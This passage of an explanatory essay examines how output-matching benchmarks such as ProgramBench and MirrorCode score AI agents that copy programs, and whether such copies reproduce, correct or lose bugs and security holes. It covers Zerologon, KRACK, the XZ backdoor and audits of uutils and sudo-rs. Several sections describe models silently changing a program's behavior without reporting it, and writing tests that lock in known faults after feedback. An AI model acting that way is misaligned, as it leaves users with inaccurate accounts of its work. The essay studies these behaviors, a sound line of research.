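| 38 | 732 | 95.06 percent | 1 | 0 |
| 39 | 731 | 94.94 percent | 0 | 0 |

None of these rules penalizes a correction that no test touches, and even 770 random tests would often miss a rare quirk. ProgramBench's tests are not random, though, because the agent that wrote them could read the source code and was trying to reach every line, including code for unusual cases that the copying agent may never think to try.

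A correction can also affect many tests. Egashira and colleagues planted faults in the reference programs, each meant to break a single test. Before they refined the faults, only 32 percent broke just that test. On average, a fault also broke 1.45 percent of the other tests, which would be about 11 in a suite of 770. Corrections may have similar effects, since they also change a program's behavior at one point. The copy of Excel that drops the false leap day but keeps the same starting date is an extreme case.

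When a grader requires every test to pass, correcting a bug lowers the score only if the copy is otherwise perfect. No agent had produced a perfect copy when ProgramBench launched, so correcting a bug would not have changed that score. The penalty appears as agents improve. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one unusual case in a command for changing dates. Epoch AI considers these copies nearly perfect but does not count them as solved. If passing 99 percent of tests were enough, MirrorCode's total at launch would have been 21 solved programs instead of 17.

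There is a reasonable argument for being this strict. Yang and colleagues point out that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw and that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how much of a program works. A compression tool that fails only the test for restoring a file would pass nearly all its tests and be useless. The grader only checks whether outputs match, so it cannot distinguish this failure from a deliberate correction. An agent also gets no credit for reporting a correction, and changing that would require different scoring rules.

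Strict grading also makes mistakes in the tests matter more. One of ProgramBench's published examples checks whether zstd, a compression tool, detects a damaged file. The test compresses 4,096 random bytes, sets the middle byte of the compressed file to 255 and requires zstd to report an error. Random data does not compress, so the middle byte is random too, and it is already 255 in about one of every 256 runs. The file is then undamaged, and a perfect copy fails the test for correctly reporting no error. Running the test a few times on the reference program would rarely expose the flaw.

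In training, the effect of a small loss in score depends on how the developer uses scores to change the model. DeepSeek trained R1 by having it attempt each problem several times and comparing the attempts. It subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Training made attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

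Suppose a model makes eight copies of a program that are identical except that seven reproduce a quirk and one corrects it. If the score is the share of 770 tests passed, the seven get 1 and the corrected copy gets 0.9987. Because the scores are so close together, dividing by their spread enlarges the difference, giving the corrected copy a value of −2.65 and the others +0.38, the same values that scores of 0 and 1 would produce. If the copies also differ in many other ways and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correction lowers a copy's value by only about 0.013. Under this method, correcting a rare quirk would hardly matter while a model's copies were poor. Once they were nearly perfect, a score based on the share of tests passed could discourage the correction as strongly as one that required every test to pass.

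### Whether the hidden tests are fair

An agent can match a quirk only if it can discover it. Yang and colleagues argue that this is always possible in ProgramBench, because the agent can run the reference program on any input that a test uses. They treat the program as "the complete specification" and do not separate meaningful behavior from accidents. They consider that distinction too subjective, because the eighth decimal place of a result may be irrelevant in one program and essential in another that calculates a satellite's path.

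They also report that they checked all 200 programs and found no tests that use undocumented flags (options such as "-v" that a user adds to a command) or undocumented subcommands (which select one of a program's functions). The critic who raised the fairness problem named two counterexamples, both subcommands of seqtk, a small tool for working with DNA sequences. One finds runs of the same base, and the other, kfreq, counts short sequences. According to the critic, the hidden tests use both subcommands even though the documentation given to agents doesn't mention them, and the agent that wrote the tests had noted that they were undocumented.

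The critic's evidence is more specific than the published account of the audit. For details of the audit, Yang and colleagues refer to an appendix that mainly discusses whether tests depend on rounding or on the order in which a program stores its data. They identified five programs whose tests could depend on either, but found no tests that did. Elsewhere they say they reviewed every program for functions that an agent could not discover, but they do not explain how they searched or mention seqtk's two subcommands. If the critic is right about either subcommand, the audit's count of zero is wrong.

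Both subcommands are still discoverable in Yang and colleagues' sense, because an agent that typed "seqtk kfreq" would see a response. But five lowercase letters can form about 11.9 million names, and an agent would have little reason to start guessing unless it remembered the name from seqtk's public source code. Failing one test of a hidden subcommand would prevent a perfect score on seqtk but barely change the share of tests passed. The dispute concerns one program out of 200, so it does not explain why every model scored zero at launch.

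MirrorCode's developers tried to avoid the problem by screening out programs that seemed unfair to copy, but a fair program can still have bugs. A programmer who tried to rebuild some of the candidates by hand recalled never getting a perfect score, even with a tool that generated inputs to search for differences from the original. Reproducing a bug meant working out what the original author had intended and what had gone wrong, then making a clean design worse to produce the same wrong values.

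Suppose three commands in a program read dates, and one of them uses its own faulty code. In a well-designed copy, all three commands would share one piece of date-reading code. To match the original, a programmer or an agent has to add a second, faulty version for one command. Because the grader compares only outputs, the agent gains nothing by leaving a comment that explains why the faulty version is there.

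## Whether language models copy bugs or correct them

A grader that compares outputs rewards an agent for reproducing a bug, but the agent may not reproduce it. Whether it does depends largely on how the bug could get into the copy. The agent may write the bug from memory because similar code was in its training data, or read it in source code it was given. It may also observe the bug by running the reference program, then write code that produces the same outputs.

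Suppose an agent has to copy Excel's calendar. Programmers have published a lot of code that handles Excel's dates, so the agent might remember the false leap day without ever running Excel. If it had the source code of Lotus 1-2-3, it might translate a leap-year check that ignores the century rule. If it could only run Excel, it would have to enter day 60 and check the result.

Systems that translate C into Rust read the original code. ProgramBench and MirrorCode hide it, so their agents have to rely on observation and on whatever they remember of programs whose code is public.

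### Bugs remembered from training

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess et al., 2026) tested whether models are more likely to write a bug if it was in their training data. The study used 16,899 pairs of Java statements from open-source projects, each pair containing a bug and its later fix. The models were Mellum-4B, SmolLM3 and three sizes of StarCoder2. All five are small by current standards, but they learned to program mainly from Stack v2, a public collection of code, so the researchers could look up what was in their training data.

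The collection takes up 68 terabytes, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched a compact index of it. The index records a 50-character sequence, ignoring spaces, at every 50th character of each file. Any 99-character passage must contain at least one of these sequences in full, so the researchers extended shorter statements with the code on either side. A pair can still end up in the wrong group, because a bug and its fix may differ by only a few characters, which the matching sequence may not include.

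| What the training data contained | Pairs | Share | Average number of project changes before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67 percent | 4,735 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14 percent | 6,373 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13 percent | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7 percent | 14,152 |

Bugs that appeared in the training data without their fixes had usually survived for a long time, so other software had more time to depend on them.

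For each pair, the models received the code before the statement and wrote five continuations. Al-Kaswan and colleagues checked whether any continuation exactly matched the bug or the fix. The models reproduced bugs substantially more often than fixes in all four groups, and did so most often when the training data contained only the bug. When the training data contained only the fix, StarCoder2 was slightly more likely to write the fix, but there was little or no difference for SmolLM3.

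Memorization can't fully explain why models produce more bugs than fixes, because bugs also outnumbered fixes when the training data contained neither version. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the bugs resemble mistakes programmers often make. The preceding code may also fit both versions equally well, which would leave a model no basis for choosing the correct one.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues got different results when they used the models' probabilities to score both versions of each statement in several ways. A language model writes code in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. When the researchers scored a statement by its least probable token, the fix scored better in 68 to 79 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the group. When they used the average probability, the result depended on which version the model had seen in training.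 For the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2, the fix scored better in 60 percent of pairs if only the fix was in the training data, but in only 38 percent if only the bug was.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model in some sense "knows" the fix should be more probable, even though it often writes the bug. The least probable token is weak evidence for this, because the chance of writing a whole statement is the product of all its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a bug has three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and its fix has four with probabilities 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. The fix has the higher minimum, 0.4 against 0.3. But the model would write the bug with probability

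0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.192

and the fix with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.128,

so the bug would appear 1.5 times as often. Fixes in the data were longer than bugs on average, which lowers their products.

The effect of training data also varied by type of bug. When the fix replaced one operator with another, such as a plus sign with a minus sign, the scores favored the fix whatever the model had seen. When the fix changed a number, the scores tended to favor the version in the training data. By one measure, Mellum-4B favored the fix by 87 pairs to 31 if it had seen only the fix, and the bug by 102 to 56 if it had seen only the bug. The difference between operators and numbers may arise because the surrounding code often shows which operator makes sense but reveals less about whether a limit should be 50 or 60.

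### How much of the copying is memory

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and compared the next line it wrote with the bug and the fix. On average, 151 lines matched the fix or were closer to it than to the bug, and 149 matched the bug or were closer to it. The rest resembled neither. They did not run the code, so some of the lines closer to the bug may have worked.

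One study of seven models reports that 44.44 percent of the buggy lines they wrote were identical to the historical bug, although the rates it lists for the individual models average 36.7 percent. Those rates range from 15 percent for Gemma-7B to 82.61 percent for GPT-4o. In a separate test, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had a rate of 36.52 percent. The seven models reproduced 495 fixes and 415 bugs exactly, so the study does not support the finding that models reproduce bugs more often than fixes.

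A model may produce the same bug as a programmer without having memorized it. In a Java method that compared two paths, p1 and p2, the programmer wrote p1 on a line that should have used p2, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. The model may have memorized the line, or it may have repeated p1 for the same reason the programmer did.

Guo and colleagues also tested two of the models on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. The share of GPT-4o's buggy lines that exactly matched the historical bug fell from 83 percent to 21 percent (117 of 567), while Gemma-7B's rose from 15 to 19 percent. GPT-4o had probably memorized many of the older bugs. The newer results suggest that around a fifth of a model's buggy lines may match a historical bug without much memorization. The two collections also contain different kinds of code, which could explain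 some of the change.

Models can remember what code does without remembering its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of a function from their training data and had a coding agent compare the completed function with the original on about ten inputs. They also tested an earlier version of each model, not yet trained on that data, to rule out functions that any good model would write. Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the functions behaved like the original only when the later model wrote them, and most of these had quite different wording. An agent could therefore carry a remembered rule into a copy written in another language. Meeus and colleagues did not look at bugs, and they counted a function as equivalent if it matched the original on 80 percent of inputs, so even an equivalent function might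 lack the original's quirks.

An agent that relies on memory may also reproduce the wrong version of a program. If the reference program is an old release and the model memorized a later one, the model may include a bug fix that the tests reject. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found only the fix in the training data about twice as often as only the bug.

### Bugs in code that a model reads

When OpenAI introduced Codex, an early code-writing model, in 2021, it reported that subtle bugs in a prompt's code led the model to write worse code than it was capable of.

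In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how much a bug in unfinished code affects a model's ability to complete it. They took solutions to short Python problems, replaced an operator with its opposite, such as + with −, and asked models to finish the program from a point after the change. One model, CodeGen-2B, solved 54.9 percent of the problems when the unfinished code was correct, 3.1 percent when it contained the bug, and 9.3 percent when it received no unfinished code. In the most common failure, the model continued as it would have after correct code.

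These models could only add code after the bug, so the result shows that they usually failed to notice it or work around it. It does not show what they would have done if they could have changed the faulty line, as current agents can.

More recent experiments have models write or judge tests, which better indicates what output they treat as correct. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave four models Java code with a correct statement of what it should return, and asked whether the statement was right. Given the whole surrounding class and its documentation, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60 percent of the correct statements when the code was correct, but 47 percent when the code had a planted bug. The other three models showed the same tendency.

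Descriptive names helped the models recognize what the code was meant to do. From the test name "shouldThrowForExistingPath", for instance, a reader can infer that the code should throw an error when a path already exists. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced such names with ones like "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5 to 47.1 percent.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on much larger programs. They planted faults in 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model had shown a test could catch. They then gave Claude the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the differences between the two. Claude had up to six turns to write a test,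 with access to the results of running it.

Depending on the project, between 8 and 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent did the reverse and exposed the fault. The remaining tests passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error, and Claude wrote a test that required that error.

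The rules of the experiment partly explain this result. Charoosaei and colleagues had Claude revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, as existing test-writing tools do. A test that exposed the fault counted as a failed attempt, so Claude had a reason to change it. They kept such a test only if Claude ran out of turns before making it pass. ProgramBench screens tests similarly, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to what happens when a model both reads a bug and sees its effects, though it does not show how much each contributes.

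A test that passes only when a fault is present can keep that fault in the code for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through the later changes in their sample, and 83 to 91 percent still required the fault at the end.

### Silent corrections

Models can also err by writing what a program was probably meant to do rather than what it does. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, took short public programs and changed about one line in each to alter its behavior. They showed eight models only the changed program and asked for tests that would pass on it.

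One program reads a number n and then n words, and prints the number of distinct words. Haroon and colleagues changed it to read only n − 1 words. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct words and an expected output of 10, but the changed program read only nine of them and printed 9.

When given a changed program, language models often wrote tests that fitted the original version, which they had not been shown. In a study by Haroon and colleagues, eight models wrote 119,163 tests for changed programs, and 23,977 of the tests failed. When the researchers ran the failed tests on the original programs, 23,737 of them (99 percent) passed, or about a fifth of all the tests written. The 99 percent figure is probably higher than it would be for most software, because they used only programs for which the model had already written a full set of passing tests.

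Haroon and colleagues think the models relied on patterns from training. A model might also have inferred that a program that asks for n words should read n words, or it might have missed a two-character change. Any of these could lead a model to produce the same test and, in an exact-matching task, the same wrong copy, but only an agent that had noticed the difference could have reported it.

This looks like the opposite of what Charoosaei and colleagues found. The experiments used different models and programs, but feedback probably explains much of the difference. Haroon and colleagues let a model try again only if its tests would not compile, so it got no feedback showing that the program printed 9. Claude Haiku was shown its failing tests and could revise them several times. This suggests that a model's first guess often matches what the program should do, while repeated comparison with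 the real outputs moves its answer toward the buggy behavior. An agent copying a reference program can make any number of these comparisons, but only on the inputs it chooses to try.

A model that sees only a description of a program has no bug to copy. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment with ten real bugs from Defects4J in which five models received a written requirement but no code. The checks they wrote agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. An agent that writes most of its copy from a manual and runs the reference program only occasionally may behave similarly.

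### Corrections in translated and updated code

A translator has the original code and is usually told to preserve its behavior, but it may still make improvements. Hassnain counted a few such improvements as defects in C-to-Rust translations.

In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) studied updates within one language. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Codex, to update 100 PHP files to a current version of the language. The files came from a 2014 version of WordPress, the website software. They told the models to keep all inputs, outputs and side effects the same. Each model saw one file at a time and could not run anything.

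Without any changes, 83 of the 100 files passed every check under the new version of PHP. After the best model updated them, only 59 passed. Rector, a conventional tool that applies fixed rewriting rules, left 82 passing. Of the 83 files that passed originally, 73 needed no changes for the new version, and the models broke between 36 and 60 percent of those.

Some of the changes look like silent corrections. One function returned an error object when it received an unsupported option. Gemini 2.5 Pro made it throw an exception instead, which is the more modern way to signal an error, but the code that called the function expected the object. Other updated files returned the number 123 where the original returned the text "123", or rejected types of values that the original accepted. A reviewer who saw only the new file might approve of all these changes.

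Most of the failures, however, came from broken code rather than corrections. For each model, 66 to 81 percent of the checks that stopped passing were in files that no longer loaded or that crashed on a tested path. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, added a declaration that PHP does not allow, and the whole file stopped working. The study shows that models often make unnecessary changes, even when told to preserve behavior, but it does not give a figure for how often they silently correct bugs. Neither does Hassnain's count, because most of the original C programs had no known bugs to correct.

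### Why sensible guesses fail on quirks

An agent can try only a tiny share of a program's possible inputs, so it has to guess what the program does on the rest. A model trained on a lot of code can usually guess well because it has learned what to expect from programs, but the same expectations lead it to miss quirks.

Suppose a program calculates postage. Its manual gives a price of $5 for parcels up to 10 kilograms and $8 for heavier ones. Because of a bug, the program charges $8 for a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms. An agent tries parcels of 1, 4, 12 and 30 kilograms, and every result agrees with the manual.

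Let S be the possibility that the program follows the manual everywhere, and Q the possibility that it has this quirk. Bayes' rule describes how the results should change the odds between them:

P(Q | results) / P(S | results) = P(Q) / P(S) × P(results | Q) / P(results | S).

Both possibilities give the same price for each of the four parcels, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A thousand more parcels would not change them either, unless one weighed exactly 10 kilograms. If one program in 100 has such a quirk, an agent that assumes there is none will be right 99 times out of 100 and will unknowingly correct the bug the other time.

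Even an agent that tries 10 kilograms may not copy the bug, because a surprising result can also come from a mistake in its own test. If the prior probability of a quirk is 1 percent and such mistakes would produce a price of $8 in 2 percent of cases, the odds of a quirk after one surprising result are 0.01 to 0.99 × 0.02, or about 1 to 2, so the agent would still have reason to think that the program follows the manual. A second, independently written test with the same result would raise the odds to about 25 to 1. An agent that stops after the first test may therefore correct the bug even though its test revealed it.

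Knowing common programming mistakes can make a quirk easier to copy. Programmers often write "less than" where they meant "at most", and that one wrong symbol would explain the postage bug. An agent that recognized the mistake could also predict that the program might overcharge at another boundary, such as 20 kilograms. The tendency to write common bugs, which Al-Kaswan and colleagues treat as a risk, could help an agent here. It would help much less with a quirk that has no familiar cause, such as a wrong price for parcels of exactly 7.3 kilograms.

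### Planting a bug in a reference program

The evidence on how agents treat bugs when they copy a program only by observing it is mostly indirect. No one appears to have published an experiment that records whether agents reproduce, correct or report a bug planted in a reference program whose code they cannot see. Egashira and colleagues planted faults in ProgramBench's reference programs, but they did so to measure how well test suites detect them. Agents with high scores on ProgramBench reproduce most of the recorded outputs, but the benchmark does not identify which of those outputs are mistakes, so the scores do not show how agents treat bugs.

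A simple experiment could test whether agents copy bugs or correct them. Researchers could write new programs, so that no model could have memorized them, and give agents only the compiled versions, so that they couldn't read the source. Each program would have a correct version and a version with one planted bug. Some agents would copy the first and others the second. Researchers could check the copies of the correct version to see how often agents make the same mistake on their own.

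The researchers would also need to record every input an agent tries. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the agent never encountered the bug or saw it and wrote something else.

| Did the agent run an input that triggers the bug? | Copy's output on that input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Intended | The agent guessed that the program behaved sensibly |
| No | Buggy | The agent made the same mistake independently, or generalized from other outputs |
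| Yes | Buggy | The agent fitted its code to the output |
| Yes | Intended | The agent corrected the bug, dismissed the result or failed to notice it |

An agent's final message would show whether it had reported the bug. Asking agents to list suspected bugs would encourage them to look for bugs, so only some should receive that request.

Experiments could test both bugs that affect many ordinary inputs and bugs that affect only a rare one. The manual could describe the right behavior, as in the postage example, or not mention it. Agents could be told to reproduce the program's behavior exactly, to write a program that follows the manual, or simply to make a copy. If agents reproduced bugs only when told to match the behavior exactly, that would suggest they were following the request. If they reproduced bugs whatever the instructions were, developers would have more reason to worry about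 copied bugs in ordinary work.

Researchers could also run the experiment on the same model before and after replication training. The training might teach agents to try more unusual inputs, or it might make them more likely to reproduce a bug after recognizing it. Either change would raise the exact-match score, so researchers would need the record of inputs and the agents' reports to tell which had happened.

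## Which security holes survive a faithful copy

A security hole is a bug or design mistake that lets people do things they should not be able to, such as read someone else's files. A faithful copy can repeat a security hole just as it can a wrong date. But many holes never show in a program's ordinary outputs, so a tester who compares those outputs cannot tell whether the copy has them.

Suppose a login program has four flaws. It ignores capitalization in passwords, which makes them easier to guess. It writes past the end of a block of memory if someone enters a very long user name. It accepts a secret maintenance password for every account. It checks passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter, so an attacker who measures the delay can learn how much of a guess was right.

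A tester who logs in with "SECRET" instead of "secret" will find that the program ignores capitalization, and to pass, a copy has to ignore it too. The overflow, the maintenance password and the delay are less likely to end up in the copy. For similar reasons, a copy can lose protections that the original had.

### Flaws in the rules

Computers in a Windows office network use a protocol called Netlogon to prove their identity to the server that checks everyone's passwords. In 2020 Tom Tervoort of the security firm Secura described a flaw in Netlogon called Zerologon. A computer proves that it knows a secret by encrypting a number with that secret. The encryption method needs a new random starting value each time, but Netlogon's rules fixed that value at zero. An attacker who did not know the secret would therefore pass this check about once in 256 attempts and could then take over the network.

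Samba, free software that lets Linux machines act as Windows servers, had the same flaw. Its developers wrote their own code but had to follow Microsoft's protocol. If Samba had started the encryption from a random value, Windows computers could not have logged in to it. But Samba's default settings since 2018 had blocked the known attack by requiring a protected connection, so only servers with older versions or changed settings were open to it.

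When Microsoft and Samba fixed the Zerologon vulnerability, they kept the flawed calculation so that existing computers could still log in, and made their servers refuse attempts that looked like the attack. A tester who compared only ordinary logins would find no difference between a patched server and an unpatched one.

KRACK, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, was a flaw in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. After the third, the device installs an encryption key and sets a packet counter to zero. The encryption is safe only if the device never uses the same key with the same count twice. But messages can get lost, so the standard lets the access point resend the third one. The device would then reinstall the key and reset the counter, and an attacker who caused this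 could decrypt some of its traffic.

Devices that followed the standard closely were vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS violated the standard by ignoring a repeated third message, so the main attack did not work on them, although a variant did. A Wi-Fi program common on Linux and Android was even more vulnerable, apparently because its developers had followed the standard's suggestion to erase the key from memory after installing it. When the third message arrived again, the program installed a key of all zeros.

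Netlogon's fixed starting value affects every login, so a copy must include it to work with other computers. The Wi-Fi flaw appears only when the third message is repeated. Manufacturers could therefore repair one device at a time, and a test would have to repeat that message to distinguish a repaired device from a faulty one.

### Memory errors with no fixed result

When the login program writes past the end of a block of memory, it overwrites whatever comes next. Depending on the compiler and on what was there, the program may crash, continue normally or give an unauthorized user administrator access. C leaves the result undefined, so there may be no stable output for a copy to match. ProgramBench discards tests whose results vary, which would remove many tests that trigger such errors.

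A copy in Rust can contain the same mistake without the security hole. Rust normally checks each access to a block of memory, so a program that tries to write past the end stops with an error. An attacker may still be able to crash it but cannot use the overflow to take control.

The sudo command lets permitted users run programs with an administrator's rights. From 2011 to 2021, it contained a memory error, nicknamed Baron Samedit, that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. According to Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody has found a memory-safety vulnerability in sudo-rs, the Rust version that the foundation maintains. Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", but fewer than 350 of the roughly 15,000 lines in sudo-rs are in such sections, not counting tests.

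Some memory errors have stable results, as SimCity's did on Windows 3.x. Comparing a copy with the original can also expose memory errors. Heimdall, one of the C-to-Rust translators that Hassnain surveyed, found kernel-memory leaks this way.

### Hidden triggers

If the maintenance password is 12 lowercase letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, and 770 random guesses have roughly a 1 in 124 trillion chance of including it. An agent that can only run the program will almost certainly leave the backdoor out, so its copy will be safer than the original and get the same score.

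A real backdoor can be even harder to trigger. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had hidden it in two releases. On some systems, the program that accepts remote logins also loaded XZ's code, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular cryptographic key run commands on the machine. Files still compressed normally, so a programmer who rebuilt XZ by comparing compressed files would have left out the backdoor without knowing it existed.

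An agent that translates source code can read the backdoor's trigger and may copy it. Tests can also involve the backdoor. The agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests had the source code, so it might have written a test that logs in with the maintenance password. A copy would then need the backdoor for a perfect score, but the agent writing the copy would have almost no way to find it. In MirrorCode, the same test might be among the visible ones, which would reveal the backdoor, and the agent could add it to pass the test.

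Software written by developers who read the original can also share its less deliberate flaws. The security firm Radically Open Security audited sudo-rs in September 2023. Ferrous Systems' *sudo-rs' first security audit* reports one moderate and two low-severity findings. The moderate finding concerned the files sudo uses to record that a user has recently entered a password. In some cases, sudo-rs could use a file outside the intended folder.

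Sudo had the same flaw. Ferrous Systems, which helped develop sudo-rs, considered it less severe in the original because of the way sudo opens files. Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, confirmed in *Session File Relative Path Traversal in sudo-rs* (2023) that this gave no protection. The sudo-rs developers had consulted Miller's code and may have carried the flaw over with the design, or they may have made the same mistake independently.

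### Protections behind unusual requests

A copy can also lose a protection that ordinary tests do not trigger. In early 2026 Cloudflare, a company that runs servers for websites, published vinext, a rewrite of the web framework Next.js. One engineer built it with coding agents in a week, for about $1,100 in model usage.

PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a rule missing from vinext, a rewrite of Next.js. Next.js can save a response and send it to later visitors, but it does not do this when the request carries login details. The Next.js documentation did not mention this exception. vinext followed the documentation, so it could save a page meant for one logged-in user and send it to everyone who visited afterwards.

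Comparing outputs could have revealed this, but only if a tester requested a page as a logged-in user and then requested it again as someone else. Tests that restart the program before every request would never show the difference.

PentesterLab also reports that Vercel, the company behind Next.js, found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical, in vinext within days, and that the security company Hacktron found 24. Vercel had a commercial reason to look for flaws in a competitor's version, but the missing rule is a clear example of an undocumented quirk that protected users.

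### The audit of uutils

The GNU coreutils are basic Linux commands, such as cp for copying files and rm for deleting them. uutils is a Rust rewrite of these commands, and the Linux distribution Ubuntu made it the default in version 25.10. Ubuntu's developer, Canonical, hired the security firm Zellic to audit uutils before the next long-term release.

Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues. Of these, 73 came from a first round covering the most sensitive commands and 40 from a second round covering the rest. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, relays from Zellic's report that seven of the first 73 were critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low in severity. Forty-four of the issues received CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalog.

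Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, lists descriptions of all 44. They fall roughly into the following groups.

| What differed from the GNU command | Number | Example | Could a comparison show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output, exit code or a crash | 18 | tr, which edits text, deleted spaces that it should have kept | Yes, on the right input |
| Files, permissions, ownership or security labels | 12 | nohup saved a program's output in a file that other users could read | Only if the tester inspects the files |
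| Behavior during a brief interval | 12 | cp left the copy of a private file readable for a moment | Almost never |
| Other effects on the system | 2 | kill could stop every process it had access to | Only if the tester monitors the rest of the system |

The cp flaw shows why a perfect score can be misleading. When a user copied a file that nobody else was allowed to read, uutils created the new file with ordinary permissions, filled it and then restricted it. A tester who examined the finished copy would have found the right contents and permissions. But another user could have opened the file before cp restricted it and kept reading it afterwards.

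Other flaws in this group arose because a command checked a file and then looked it up again by name before using it. In between, another user could make the name refer to a different file. If an administrator was running the command, it might then overwrite or reveal the wrong file. Because of these races, Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of cp, mv and rm in 26.04 but planned to switch to the Rust versions in 26.10.

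Rust may have made such mistakes more likely. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, by the Rust consultancy corrode, points out that the most convenient functions in Rust's standard library look up a file by name every time. C programmers more naturally open a file once and keep using it, so they still have the same file if someone changes the name.

Moving to Rust brought a clear benefit. The audit found no memory errors in uutils, while corrode lists nine entries from GNU release notes between 2021 and 2026, most of them describing invalid reads or writes. But an audit cannot prove that no such errors remain, and people have had decades longer to find flaws in the GNU commands.

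### Holes that stricter matching would have caught

The largest group in the table is mismatches that a tester could have seen. For example, when someone changed the permissions of several files at once, uutils returned an exit code based only on the last file. If the change failed on the first file but succeeded on the last, the command reported success, and a script could continue as though the first file were protected. Tests with only one file, or in which every change succeeded, would not have exposed the mistake.

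One flaw in uutils came from an attempt to match GNU. GNU's dd command, which copies raw data, ignores certain errors for special files such as /dev/null, which discards whatever a program writes to it. The uutils version ignored those errors for ordinary files too, so if the disk was full, it could report success and leave old data in the destination.

corrode concludes that "bug-for-bug compatibility" is a safety feature, because people write scripts that rely on what the original does. The audit supports this for up to 30 of the 44 vulnerabilities, if testers compare files and permissions as well as printed output. It supports it much less for the 12 that depend on a brief interval, where a copy can match every final result and still be unsafe.

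One of the remaining flaws, which corrode considers the worst, is in the uutils version of chroot, a command that confines a program to a chosen folder. The uutils version entered the folder before looking up a user's name, so the lookup could run code from that folder with an administrator's rights. GNU's version looks up the name first. Both versions give the same result when the folder is harmless.

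Funk, who contributes to GNU coreutils, found that three of the vulnerabilities, including the one in nohup, were still present in an up-to-date Ubuntu 26.04 system. Funk acknowledged that working on the original might lead to overestimating how much the vulnerabilities matter in practice.

### What sudo-rs left out

The developers of sudo-rs describe it as a replacement for common uses of sudo, "not an exact clone", and left out features they considered outdated or too rarely used. The original sudo has over 180,000 lines of C.

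This choice helped in July 2025, when two vulnerabilities in the original sudo became public. Neither affected sudo-rs, because it lacked the features involved, according to *sudo-rs Headed to Ubuntu* by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which started the project. An agent graded on every option of sudo would have had to build those features. It might not have repeated the flaws, but the extra code would have given it more chances to make mistakes.

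sudo-rs has had flaws of its own. Quattrin (2025), in *[MIR] rust-sudo-rs*, reviewed it before Ubuntu adopted it and listed three earlier vulnerabilities, two of them minor. Quattrin approved it but noted that the review was not a full audit. Radically Open Security's second audit, also in 2025, found nothing new. Ubuntu's *USN-7867-1* (2025) announced repairs for two more vulnerabilities that November, one of which could let a local attacker bypass authentication in certain configurations.

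The other flaw was that sudo-rs displayed a partly typed password on the screen if the prompt timed out. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-64170 Detail* traces the flaw to version 0.2.7, and version 0.2.10 fixed it. A test that always enters a full password immediately cannot reveal this flaw, however many passwords it uses.

### Flaws in code that models translate

Two studies from 2025 measured what happens to security flaws when language models translate source code. The models could read the original code, so the results do not show how an agent would do if it could only run the program.

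In *When Code Crosses Borders*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 720 code samples, of which 240 contained a known type of vulnerability and 480 contained code that protected against one. About 85 percent came from real projects, and security researchers wrote the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produced 6,000 translations. Two researchers independently judged each translation, and a third settled disagreements.

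| Translation | Vulnerable code: flaw kept | Vulnerable code: flaw gone | Protected code: new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 69.3 percent | 30.7 percent | 42.6 percent |
| Java to Go | 65.7 percent | 34.3 percent | 38.5 percent |
| PHP to Python | 75.7 percent | 24.3 percent | 41.5 percent |
| PHP to Go | 72.7 percent | 27.3 percent | 37.6 percent |
| C or C++ to Rust | 54.5 percent | 45.5 percent | 18.2 percent |
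| All | 65.4 percent | 34.6 percent | 36.9 percent |

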